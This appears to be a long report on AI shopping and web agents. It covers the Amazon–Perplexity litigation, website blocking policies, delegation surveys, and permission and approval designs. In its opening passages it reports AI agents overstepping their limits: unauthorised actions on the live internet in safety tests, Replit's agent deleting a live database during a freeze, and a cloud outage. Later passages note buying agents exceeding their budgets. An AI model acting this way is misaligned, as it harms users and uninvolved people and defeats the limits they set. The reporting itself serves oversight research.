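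Tests can count both successes and failures, so they can be used to estimate a failure rate. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported on 122 test runs with safeguards switched off. In 10 of them (8%), agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that the testers had not authorized. If the runs were independent and alike, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 14%.

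The test supports the claim that these agents could overstep their limits on the real internet when the usual protections were missing. That doesn't mean 8% of grocery orders would go the same way, because people who buy an agent get it with its safeguards on, and most give it more routine tasks than an evaluator would. The result still matters because safeguards sometimes fail, and because some people run agents with few of them. MJ Rathbun's operator, for instance, switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

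A test of this size also can't detect a rate of unauthorised actions that is low enough for a consumer product but high enough to do harm. If none of the 122 runs had gone wrong, the true rate could still have been as high as about 2.5%. If one task in 100,000 led to an unauthorised action and agents carried out 10 million tasks a day, there would be 100 such actions every day, but the 122 runs would almost certainly have shown none.

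Records of real incidents are no better for estimating a rate, because they don't count the tasks that went well. They are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 280 database entries that their search had excluded and found 23 that belonged in their collection. If the same share of all the excluded entries belonged, the collection is missing about 230 incidents beyond the 695 they analysed. The two databases they used also overlap little, which suggests that each misses many incidents.

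The incidents do show that a breach can affect people who had nothing to do with the agent. When Amazon's Kiro took a cloud service offline in China, the customers who lost the service had never used Kiro. An instruction from the user doesn't always prevent a breach. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing.

### Volume, deception and unauthorised action

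These cases involve three different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Too many submissions can overwhelm reviewers even if each is honest and useful. OSS-Scanner had curl's permission, and its email named Anthropic, but the team still had 45 reports to work through. Reviewers can limit submissions. Since October, curl has allowed each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg has considered charging a small fee for each vulnerability report, but thinks international payments and refunds would create more work and keep out some people with genuine findings.

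Projects can also increase their capacity to review submissions. Wikipedia lets editors delete obviously AI-generated drafts without the usual waiting period. In the invented queue, with 9.5 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 10 to 12 a day would cut the wait from two days to less than half a day. Reviewing curl's reports is harder to speed up because the time goes into understanding each flaw. The project has instead made reports of minor flaws public, hoping that more people will help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report and that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Funding more maintainers would help more directly.

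Deception about who is acting calls for reliable identification and a person who can be held to account. The second suspected agent on Wikipedia posed this problem, and so did MJ Rathbun's operator, who stayed anonymous even after coming forward. Identification would also make volume limits work better, since a cap of two proposals per contributor does little if one person can run fifty accounts. But it can conflict with people's anonymity, which Wikipedia strictly protects for its editors. TomWikiAssist complicated this by publishing a name that nobody had asked for and that might have been wrong. Identification can also mislead when people pose as bots. Shambaugh cites an early estimate that such people produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

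Protection for the Medicare files has to come from the portal's own access controls and from limits that the provider and user place on what the agent can do. A cap or a requirement that agents identify themselves would not have protected the files, because an agent needs to get in only once. Limits on the agent are worth having even at sites with good security, since a user who shares a password with an agent has already given it access.

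Site operators who ban all agents partly address each problem, but they also turn away agents that cause none of them. Pattison and colleagues would have operators address concrete harms by the least restrictive means available. Matplotlib's rule comes fairly close to this by letting contributors use AI but requiring a person to be involved, which slows submissions and gives the maintainers somebody to talk to. The rule excludes some good code that an agent could have supplied unaided, but that may be worth it for a project that depends on beginners becoming maintainers.

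## When websites block agents: the legal and moral dispute

When a site operator blocks agents to protect a website, the people who sent them can lose some autonomy. A nurse whose agent placed her standing grocery order has to fill the basket herself again, and a customer whose hands shake too much for small buttons may give up on the shop. But if users had a right to send agents anywhere, operators could no longer decide how people use what they have built.

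### Who had blocked agents by autumn 2026

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on the evening of 20 September 2026, twelve days after its launch. Shoppers who sent the agent to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions they had accepted as customers. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship when an agent does the buying.

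Amazon says Meta never told it that Muse would shop there, and that the agent appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use a password from secure storage without seeing it. Outsiders can't easily check either company's claims. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had already declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

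Other companies also restrict agents. The table draws on Engadget and two summaries of a report by The Verge: UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services* and VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026).

| Company | What it restricts | Reason or condition it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Shopping through outside agents such as Muse | Agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision not to take part |
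| Yelp | Agents whose providers have not paid | Access requires a data licence |
| Delta | Booking flights through outside agents | It has no connection for them, and has not confirmed blocking any deliberately |
| JPMorgan Chase | Account access through shared logins and screen scraping | Security |
| Charles Schwab | Account access | Security |
| eBay | Agents that buy for a user | Agents need eBay's permission |

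Some sites block agents by accident. Zillow, a property site, has acknowledged that its defences against scraping sometimes block agents it wants to allow, much as Walmart's checks interrupted Muse. According to VirasoroVirtual's summary, Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, explains that sites set up these defences against fraudsters and hackers, but agents trigger them too. Some users say their agents no longer work on Cars.com and Amtrak. Those companies may have started blocking agents without announcing it, or a security setting may have changed, and the failure looks the same to the user either way.

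Canal expects sites to add more of these checks, so even people who have never used an agent may have to prove several times that they are human when they buy groceries online.

Meta replied in October that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer who sent it. This is a good argument for retailers that depend on orders, and Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have made arrangements with Meta. It is weaker for Amazon, which earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. It is weaker still for a bank, which gains no sale from the agent's visit and may face a complaint if a transfer goes wrong.

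One of Amazon's own shopping agents, Buy for Me, purchases goods from other brands' websites. The Paypers notes that it identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which is more than Amazon says Muse does. But an opt-out lets Amazon shop at a brand's site until the brand objects, whereas Amazon expected Meta to contact Amazon first.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, predates Muse. Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity in late 2024 to stop using agents in its store. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

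On 4 November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Comet's assistant logged into customers' accounts and placed orders while its requests looked like ordinary browsing. Amazon also said that Perplexity had ignored several demands to stop, and that private account information passed through Perplexity's servers. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the suit an attempt to keep out agents because they don't look at advertisements.

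The main question in the case was whether Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law that carries criminal penalties and also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information from it. Amazon also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

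On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains one side while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put it on hold while Perplexity appealed, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

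According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung said at the June hearing that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy." He suggested that perhaps the user gives Perplexity a key, and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers.

On 4 August the panel threw out the injunction, treating the assistant instead as a tool and holding that the *user* is the one who accesses Amazon. Rijo (2026) explains the judges' reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which covers people and companies but not software, and to access a computer means to enter it. Comet runs on the user's machine and loads Amazon's pages there, like any browser. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the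 panel, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, and the judges did not think that exchanging screenshots and instructions with a user's computer amounted to entering Amazon's computers.

Amazon's claim under a California computer law failed for the same reason. The state law defines access more broadly, but it still applies to the person who causes the access, and the judges had decided that person was the user.

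*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the panel also worried that, on Amazon's reading of the law, ordinary people might have committed a crime by using an agent. Courts are supposed to read unclear criminal laws narrowly. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the panel wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

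Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September. On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint, now accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with data from Perplexity's own servers. The panel had relied on a particular description of how Comet works, so the ruling could lose much of its force if that description is wrong.

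Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge thought a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim would presumably avoid the problem that software isn't a person. By 1 December, the judge had cut parts of the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon has yet to prove those claims.

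### What the ruling leaves open

The August ruling is narrower than supporters of agents may think. The panel decided who had accessed Amazon's computers, but not whether a customer's permission outweighs the shop's refusal, a distinction that ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) also draws. The case was at an early stage, and the panel was ruling on whether Amazon was likely to win. In the passage McCarthy quotes, the judges say they are not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

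They wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its users accept. Amazon relied on those terms in its notice to Muse users, but they may be hard to use against an agent provider. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that the rules on agents in Amazon's conditions are addressed to its users, not to companies like Perplexity. Amazon's complaints about Muse are mostly about Meta, but the people who accepted the conditions are Amazon's own customers. Amazon can close their accounts or, in principle, sue them, but a shop would rather not do either to its customers.

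The judges also said that they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable for civil wrongs. One possible claim is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's movable property and which courts have applied to servers. Pattison and colleagues describe two such cases with different outcomes. In 2000, a court barred an auction aggregator whose crawler accounted for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In 2003, California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim over mass emails to its employees because the emails had not damaged or impaired its servers. A site operator would therefore probably need evidence of harm, and one shopper's agent rarely slows a site down.

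The ruling may not protect agents that browse from cloud computers supplied by their providers, as Muse and OpenAI's Dots do. Comet runs on the user's own machine, and the Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that its provider's servers did not access Amazon's. When Muse opens a shop's page, a machine arranged by Meta contacts the shop, which looks more like Judge Tung's description of a company entering with a borrowed key. A court might still decide that the user is in charge, because the user gave the agent the task.

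Users may also have reason to worry if their side wins. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, asks where users stand if they are the ones accessing the site. Amazon might bring claims against them instead. He doesn't want people to have to check whether they are allowed to visit each website, but he also sees that operators need legal backing against hostile traffic, and he expects them to claim more than they need. A ruling that treats the agent as the user's tool protects users' choice of software but also makes them answerable for the actions of software that most of them cannot inspect.

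### The argument for a right to send an agent

Pattison and colleagues published their paper on 16 July 2026, less than three weeks before the Ninth Circuit ruled on the appeal. They thought a legal standard was forming that would require an agent to have permission from both the user and the platform. The ruling didn't settle whether both are required. Most of the paper's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because Pattison and colleagues want to change the law.

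Under their *delegation* principle, a user who is entitled to use a service can do so through an authorised delegate, and the delegate doesn't need an entitlement of its own. For example, a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient carries the patient's authority, and a hospital that refused to listen to the relative would be blocking the patient. An agent is this kind of delegate if it stays within its delegated scope and the limits that bind its user, so there should be a strong presumption against blocking it. They also offer a simpler version, in which the agent is a tool like a browser, and websites shouldn't treat people differently because of the browser they use.

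The medical example is strongest for users who can't manage a website themselves. It is less persuasive for someone who could shop in person but would rather not, since that person can still shop if the agent is refused. The argument also depends on what the original entitlement covers. A museum ticket entitles visitors to see the paintings, but not to set up a tripod in front of them. Amazon can say that its customers only ever had a right to shop by the means it allows. To show that the entitlement covers agents, Pattison and colleagues need a further reason why the operator shouldn't get to choose the means.

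Pattison and colleagues also consider the objection that services often forbid customers to share an account with another person, and so could forbid sharing one with an agent. They answer that a person who borrows an account gets something they might otherwise have paid for, while an agent gets no private benefit and would never have been a customer. That is true of the software, but the company behind it does benefit. Meta plans to take a fee on purchases, and according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, it has disclosed that people's use of Muse can influence the advertisements they see. Pattison and colleagues would forbid an agent to collect training data on an errand, since the user didn't authorise that, but they don't explain what should happen when the provider profits from the errand itself.

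The *transparency* principle requires disclosure from both website operators and agents. Operators should disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why, because users can't choose sensibly between agents, or decide to leave a website, if it blocks agents in secret. Operators might do this in a permission manifest, a file that agents can read automatically. Agents should identify themselves and the people they act for, because operators can't respect a user's authority if they can't tell an authorised agent from a scraper using the same login. Where a person could visit anonymously, the agent would show only that somebody had authorised it.

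Perplexity has faced accusations on this point before. Pattison and colleagues cite an August 2025 post in which Cloudflare, which sells protection against crawlers, accused the company of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers" to get around sites' instructions. Because the accusation concerned crawlers, it has little bearing on whether a customer may send Comet's assistant to a shop, but it helps explain why operators don't simply take an agent provider's word about its traffic.

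Muse would fail the transparency test too. In an engineering account quoted by Search Engine Journal, Meta says that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Meta's published list of its crawlers gives no name for Muse, so Amazon had no name to list for it in its robots.txt file.

But Meta might have gained little by supplying a name. On 22 September, Amazon's file listed 99 named programs that were to stay out of the entire site, including Google's shopping agent, which Amazon can recognise by name. As long as operators can refuse any agent for any reason, an agent that identifies itself mainly becomes easier to block. Meta therefore has little reason to identify Muse before it has some assurance of access, and Amazon has no reason to offer access to an agent that hides its identity. The two duties would probably have to take effect together, because a regulator that imposed only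 the duty on agents would give operators a complete list of agents to exclude.

Under the principle of *proportional restriction*, an operator may restrict agents only in response to a concrete risk, which incidents or safety tests can show. Pattison and colleagues reason that a private party with power over what others may lawfully do should use it only when necessary, and in the least restrictive way. The restriction must therefore suit its aim, be the mildest measure that achieves it, and do no more harm than good. Server load, fraud, the privacy of third parties and the sale of controlled substances could justify limits, but keeping customers locked in or holding off a competitor could not.

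JPMorgan's rule does fairly well on these checks, at least as its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, described it in October. He objected to agents that move money by using a customer's login details and reading the screen, and said that the bank blocks those *methods* where it can. Amazon's block does worse. If Amazon's worry is that Muse hides its identity and holds passwords, it could take the milder measure of admitting agents that identify themselves and log in more safely. Its treatment of Google's agent suggests that it wouldn't accept such agents either, although it may have other objections to Google's.

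The three checks resemble those that constitutional courts apply to governments, and it isn't obvious that a shop should have to pass them. People can't easily escape their government's rules, but a customer turned away by one florist can go to another. The principle makes more sense for services that people can't easily replace, such as the bank that holds their mortgage or a marketplace that sells what few others do. A small forum run by two volunteers has hardly any power over anyone. It also has no security team to document a concrete risk, so a rule that required evidence would be hardest on small operators like these.

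### The site operators' case

Operators pay for their servers, and American law generally lets them choose whom to deal with. Pattison and colleagues look to new legislation partly because the Supreme Court affirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies have no general duty to help their competitors. They also argue on moral grounds that the law has long protected screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, and ad blockers, though both change how people receive a site. They add that platforms that call themselves neutral marketplaces, partly to avoid liability for what users do there, shouldn't then dictate how people reach them.

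That reply is stronger against a marketplace than against an airline that sells its own seats. It also leaves out what agents do after they read a page. Unlike a screen reader, which changes how one person receives information, an agent can place orders, open returns and send messages, all of which create work and obligations for the business.

Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which normally has an agreement with the restaurants it collects from. Restaurants have good reason to want one, since customers who receive cold food may blame the kitchen. Amazon similarly complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history, though those pages also steer shoppers for Amazon's benefit. The comparison omits that a Muse user already has an Amazon account. In that respect, using Muse is like sending a neighbour to pick up a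 takeaway, which doesn't require the restaurant's agreement. Unlike the neighbour, however, Muse acts for thousands of users, and its developer plans to take a cut of each purchase.

An operator's autonomy also includes choosing whom to deal with, whether or not it can prove harm. A bookseller may have opened her shop partly to talk to customers about what they read. If she has to justify every refusal to a regulator, she loses some control over her own affairs even if she wins each time. Pattison and colleagues give this interest little weight. They defend operators' interests in keeping servers stable and preventing fraud, but reject a bare right to decide how people gain access. That seems too strict for a bookseller, but it is easier to defend for a company whose decision shuts millions of people out of a large part of online retail, because many more people's choices depend on it.

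Liability gives operators a more practical reason to refuse. A shop has to handle the return when an agent orders the wrong pushchair, and a bank has to deal with the complaint when an agent sends money to the wrong account. Barnum warned that customers who hand over their login details could be responsible for what an agent does, but that is the bank's view, and a customer who has lost her savings will probably dispute it. An operator that had to admit every authorised agent would take on these disputes for software it did not choose and can't examine. A right of access would be fairer to operators if agent providers had to compensate both operators and users for the agents' mistakes.

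Shared passwords make the problem worse because a password gives access to the whole account. A user who wants an agent to buy one jar of miso also gives it access to years of past orders. The Paypers reports Amazon's argument that an undisclosed third party then moves through customer accounts. The customer has consented to this, but a shop that sees only a valid login can't tell the customer from an agent or a thief, and it may have to treat all three with suspicion. The account may also contain other people's information, such as the address of a friend who once received a present.

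Pattison and colleagues answer this by limiting their right to an "appropriately authenticated" agent, so it would not protect one that borrows a password and poses as its user. If Amazon's description of Muse is accurate, their principles would let Amazon refuse it, at least until Meta changed how it works. They would then expect Amazon to accept a login that gives the agent only the powers its task requires. Websites that require agents to authenticate themselves must also give them a way to do so, because a bank that forbids password sharing but offers no safer login has in practice banned agents.

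The two sides disagree more sharply about advertising, because Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising income could ever justify a block. Perplexity treats protecting Amazon's advertising income as the real motive for the lawsuit. That may well be one motive, but it doesn't make the security complaints false. A fair test would be to examine the evidence for each complaint and ask whether Amazon would admit agents that had resolved it. If small sites can't protect the advertising income they depend on, users' agents may also have fewer pages to read.

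Some online spaces stop serving their purpose if agents take part. Pattison and colleagues give support groups as an example and accept that operators may keep agents out, but they treat this as an exception that needs concrete justification. In a forum for bereaved parents, a member is entitled to read and post, but the other members have agreed to talk with people in the same position. She can't hand her place in that conversation to an agent, just as a student can't send someone else to sit an exam. An agent that only read the forum and summarised it for her would intrude less, although other members might reasonably object to their messages passing through a company's servers. For groups like this, the default should be that members can keep agents out without having to prove anything.

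Wikipedia's treatment of TomWikiAssist, the agent that wrote articles there in March, is less disputed. Pattison and colleagues consider it fully compatible with their principles. The harm to volunteer reviewers was visible, and the right to edit never included a right to ignore the site's rules on generated text.

A right to send an agent is therefore easiest to justify where people can't easily switch to another service, and where the agent identifies itself, has only the powers it needs and belongs to a provider that compensates people for its mistakes. The agents in the 2026 disputes met few of these conditions. Operators can't be blamed for refusing an agent that conceals what it is, but security isn't a good enough reason to refuse every agent, however well behaved.

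### What lawmakers have proposed

Some of this could happen in the United States without a new law. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could act against secret blocking. A company might be deceiving its subscribers if it sells a subscription as full access but secretly slows down their agents. They concede that the commission can't declare a general right of access for agents, because courts have recently struck down several of its major rules. Operators would therefore have to disclose their blocks but could keep them in place.

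Congress could go further. On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act (Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act). Pattison and colleagues say their own work "sits very close" to it. A discussion draft invites comments before a bill is introduced and has no legal force, so companies could not rely on it in that autumn's disputes. Warner is also behind the ACCESS Act of 2025, which concerns people's ability to move their data between platforms. Pattison and colleagues see users' agents as another route to that goal. As of July, they knew of no state legislation that addressed agents.

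Their analysis of Europe is brief. They note that European privacy law pressures sites to restrict scraping, which may make operators more cautious about all automated visitors. They also say that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, and the Data Act, which covers access to data, further restrict blanket scraping in special circumstances. They identify no European rule on whether a shop must admit a customer's agent.

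## Limiting what is delegated so that users keep the decisions

Even when a site lets an agent in, the agent's user still has to decide how much to delegate. The nurse with the Friday grocery order may be glad to let an agent buy her food but still want to choose her own holiday. Asking her to approve every step is a poor way to protect that choice, because people stop reading the requests. Designers have therefore looked for limits that users can set once, and for checks that interrupt them only when something important is at stake.

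### What people want to keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person was given nine of 45 scenarios, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life. For each scenario, they rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication (2.37), learning (2.26), household tasks (2.09), personal finance (2.07), work (1.96), physical health (1.95) and creative work (1.93). Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. Even for travel, only 21% of answers were for handing over the entire task. People were more divided on personal finance than its average suggests, with 17% of answers for handing over the entire task and 19% for handing over none of it.

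The table shows the factors associated with wanting more automation, after adjusting for the area of life and people's backgrounds. The odds ratios come from a simpler version of the analysis. A ratio above 1 means people were more likely to choose a higher answer.

| Factor | Change in automation wanted (0–4 scale) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent, one point higher out of five | +0.47 | 3.03 |
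| Wanting the AI to lead, one point higher | +0.20 | 1.64 |
| Having used AI for the same task | +0.16 | 1.42 |
| Expecting to save money, one point higher | +0.07 | 1.36 |
| Worrying that life would be less fulfilling, one point higher | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Worrying about privacy, one point higher | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.95 (not significant) |

Trust stands out, but these results are associations and don't establish causes. People may find it easier to trust an agent with a task they would love to be rid of, and wanting the AI to lead is nearly the same as wanting it to do more. The privacy result doesn't mean that people accept any use of their data, because someone who worries about privacy may also trust the agent less, and the analysis would then attribute the effect to trust.

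Wheeler and colleagues split delegation into four parts, arguing that a single scale from "no AI" to "all AI" is too crude. *Execution* is how much of the work the agent does, and *collaboration* is how involved the person stays. *Leadership* is how much the agent directs the activity. *Authority* is whether important actions still need a person's approval. For example, an agent planning a holiday could do all the searching and suggest the route, while its user looks through the options with it and decides whether to pay.

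The survey supports part of this. People who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want the agent to do less of it. Of 2,156 written answers about how the AI should work, 66% asked for help or joint work, 48% asked the AI to do the task itself, and 26% asked for both. One person wanted an appointment-scheduling agent to "ask for my approval before confirming".

Authority has the least support of the four. No rating question measured it, and only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request to keep review, approval or the final say. Some people may have taken that for granted, but the survey doesn't show that most users would insist on a veto.

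The participants were also imagining agents, so they never had to wait for one or fix its mistakes. About 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, and people who wanted no automation never saw the question that produced the written answers. Stated preferences may also change. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 studies and cites one in which the preferences people stated at the start of a session often differed from what they later did. Users should therefore be able to change the limits they set easily.

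### Permissions limited by task and time

A scoped permission limits what an agent may do for one task and for how long. The user might name the websites and accounts the agent may use, the most it may spend and an expiry date. The agent then works without asking until it needs to go beyond one of these limits. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits to save people's attention for decisions that need it.

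*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype with a limit of this kind. The user lists the sites the agent may visit, and a request appears on screen if the agent needs another. The agent also has its own browser, so it can't enter an email account that the user has open in theirs.

Restricting an agent to a list of sites doesn't limit what it does on those sites. An airline's site may sell hire cars and insurance as well as flights, and sharing a password gives the agent access to the whole account.

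What enforces the limit also matters. Some buying agents in the bargaining simulation by Zhu, Sun and colleagues spent more than the budget in their instructions. A payment card that declines anything over £220 is safer than a written budget because it works even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

Users can undermine these limits by setting them too loosely, as many Claude Code users do with the commands they approve in advance. Narrower permissions take more thought to write and lead to more interruptions, so people understandably avoid them. Expiry dates require less effort from the user. If the nurse's standing order lapsed every month unless she renewed it, a forgotten order would stop by itself, though one delivery might still reach an empty house first.

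### Reviewing the plan before the agent starts

Magentic-UI turns the user's request into a short list of steps in plain language. The user can rewrite, add or remove steps, and the agent does nothing until the user accepts the list. Mozannar and colleagues hope that this catches misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. In their example, an agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, and the user corrects the plan because they know that only Microsoft officially sells it.

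*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this idea with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including a currency exchange, a flight booking and a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before the agent started, while others had to accept it unchanged. Separately, some approved or corrected each step as the agent carried it out, while others let the agent run on its own.

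| What the user controlled | Average plan quality (1–5) | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% |
| Each step during execution | 3.8 | 53% |
| The plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| The plan and each step | 3.7 | 56% |

The differences in correct results were not statistically significant. Editing made the plans slightly worse on average, and this difference was significant.

Letting people edit the agent's plan had opposite effects on different tasks, which the averages obscure. In the currency exchange, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. For setting an alarm, the plan was already correct, and about 92% of people who left it alone got the right result, compared with about 79% of those who could edit it.

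Participants were bad at telling these situations apart. On the three tasks where the agent's plan had flaws, at most 27% of any group correctly judged whether to trust the plan. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Even when the plan had the top rating, the result was wrong in 235 of 717 cases, about half of them because the agent filled in some detail incorrectly. Checking each step helped most with the trip to Japan, for which the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Success rose from about 5% to 23%, so most of these trips still went wrong.

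He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time, in a simulated environment. Their software also allowed only one action per step, which caused errors that a current agent wouldn't make. The harm from editing good plans may matter more now, because better agents presumably write more good plans.

Magentic-UI's users liked plan review better. In an hour-long study with 12 people, seven edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences, and one called plan review their favourite part of the interface from a safety perspective. Three were disappointed when the agent did not take up their changes. Perhaps plan review works best for things users know better than the agent does, such as how early they are willing to get up for a flight. In the currency exchange, users had to spot a technical fault instead.

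Another test suggests that a well-informed user could make the agent much more accurate. Mozannar and colleagues gave it 162 questions that required web searches, files and some calculation. The agent answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% with help from a simulated user, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. But the simulated user was another language model, which had notes on how to solve each question and could not lose interest as a person might. It supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks.

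### Confirming only what cannot be undone

Magentic-UI's developers sorted the agent's possible actions in advance by whether they could be irreversible. Scrolling a page never is, so the agent does it without asking. Uploading a file always counts as irreversible, so the user has to allow or refuse it. Clicking a button could be either, so a second language model decides whether to ask the user.

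Six of the 12 people in the study thought the agent didn't need approval to put something in a shopping basket. Participants wanted to be asked about actions they saw as risky, such as paying, sending an email or taking out a subscription. Two preferred more requests than were strictly necessary, to be sure they didn't miss anything. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no that would let them change the plan on the spot.

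The second model can misjudge whether a click needs the user's approval, because a button marked "continue" may open another page on one site and place an order on another. Asking unnecessarily takes a few seconds of the user's time, but failing to ask could leave them paying for a flight they didn't approve.

Even a perfectly timed confirmation lets the user only accept or reject the flight the agent picked. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead show several options at important moments. This gives the user a real choice, although the agent still decides which options to show.

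### Signed spending mandates

When a user taps "approve" in an agent's app, the shop and the bank usually have to trust the provider's report that the user did so. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to give them better evidence. It relies on *mandates*, digital documents that state what the user has authorised. Each mandate is cryptographically signed with a secret key, so anyone who checks the signature can tell whether the document has changed since it was signed.

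In Google's original design, a user who is present signs the final basket, including its contents and price. A user who will be away instead signs conditions beforehand, such as a product, a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent may buy once it finds an offer that meets them. Another mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

A signed mandate makes some errors easier to sort out. If the user signed for one ticket and the agent bought two, the document shows that the user authorised only one. But the signature doesn't prove that the user read the terms, and someone who stole an unlocked phone might be able to sign too. A loosely worded mandate can also hurt the user. If the user signed for "a flight to Lisbon under £220" and the agent booked a terrible one, the airline could prove that the user had authorised it.

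Neither He and colleagues nor Mozannar and colleagues tested mandates. How well people understand the conditions they sign is an open question. He and colleagues' participants had trouble with flawed plans, which gives some reason to doubt that people understand these conditions well.

### Friction, and measures for workplaces

Some designs slow users down so that they think before approving. Mitchell and colleagues describe one in which people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. A traveller who has noted that she wants to leave after nine would be less likely to accept a six o'clock departure just because the agent proposed it. In another, the user decides whether to see the agent's suggestion. At a risky moment, the agent can also ask a question, such as what evidence would change the user's mind.

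People can get around all of these by typing anything and moving on. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, which gives providers a commercial reason to leave friction out.

Other measures in their inventory require less of the user. The agent can finish a group of related actions and present them together, so that the user sees how they fit. Ordinary software can check facts that need no judgement, such as whether the dates on a booking match the request. For web agents, this last measure seems the most worthwhile, because the software applies the same check to the hundredth booking as to the first.

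Mitchell and colleagues propose workplace measures for organisations whose staff supervise agents, including compulsory breaks, shifts, and rotation between work done with and without AI. Staff would regularly practise the task unaided and learn to notice when their attention is flagging. Whoever approves an agent's work should not benefit from the approval, and employers should drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny. Few of these measures help someone who supervises a single agent at home.

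Mitchell and colleagues tested none of these measures. Many have some support from research on other kinds of automation or on AI that only gives advice, but they may not work for agents that shop and book. Others are new proposals, such as checking whether an agent's explanations become more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

Monitoring how carefully people review, for example by planting errors, has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues call it a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could use the data to judge performance. Staff might also learn to score well without reviewing carefully. If an employer measures how long each review takes, a tired reviewer can leave the window open and do something else.

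### Logs and undo

A log lets the user check the agent's work afterwards. Magentic-UI records the agent's actions, with screenshots, under each step of the plan. Several people in the study found the screenshots especially useful. But one participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". Others looked closely only if the result seemed wrong.

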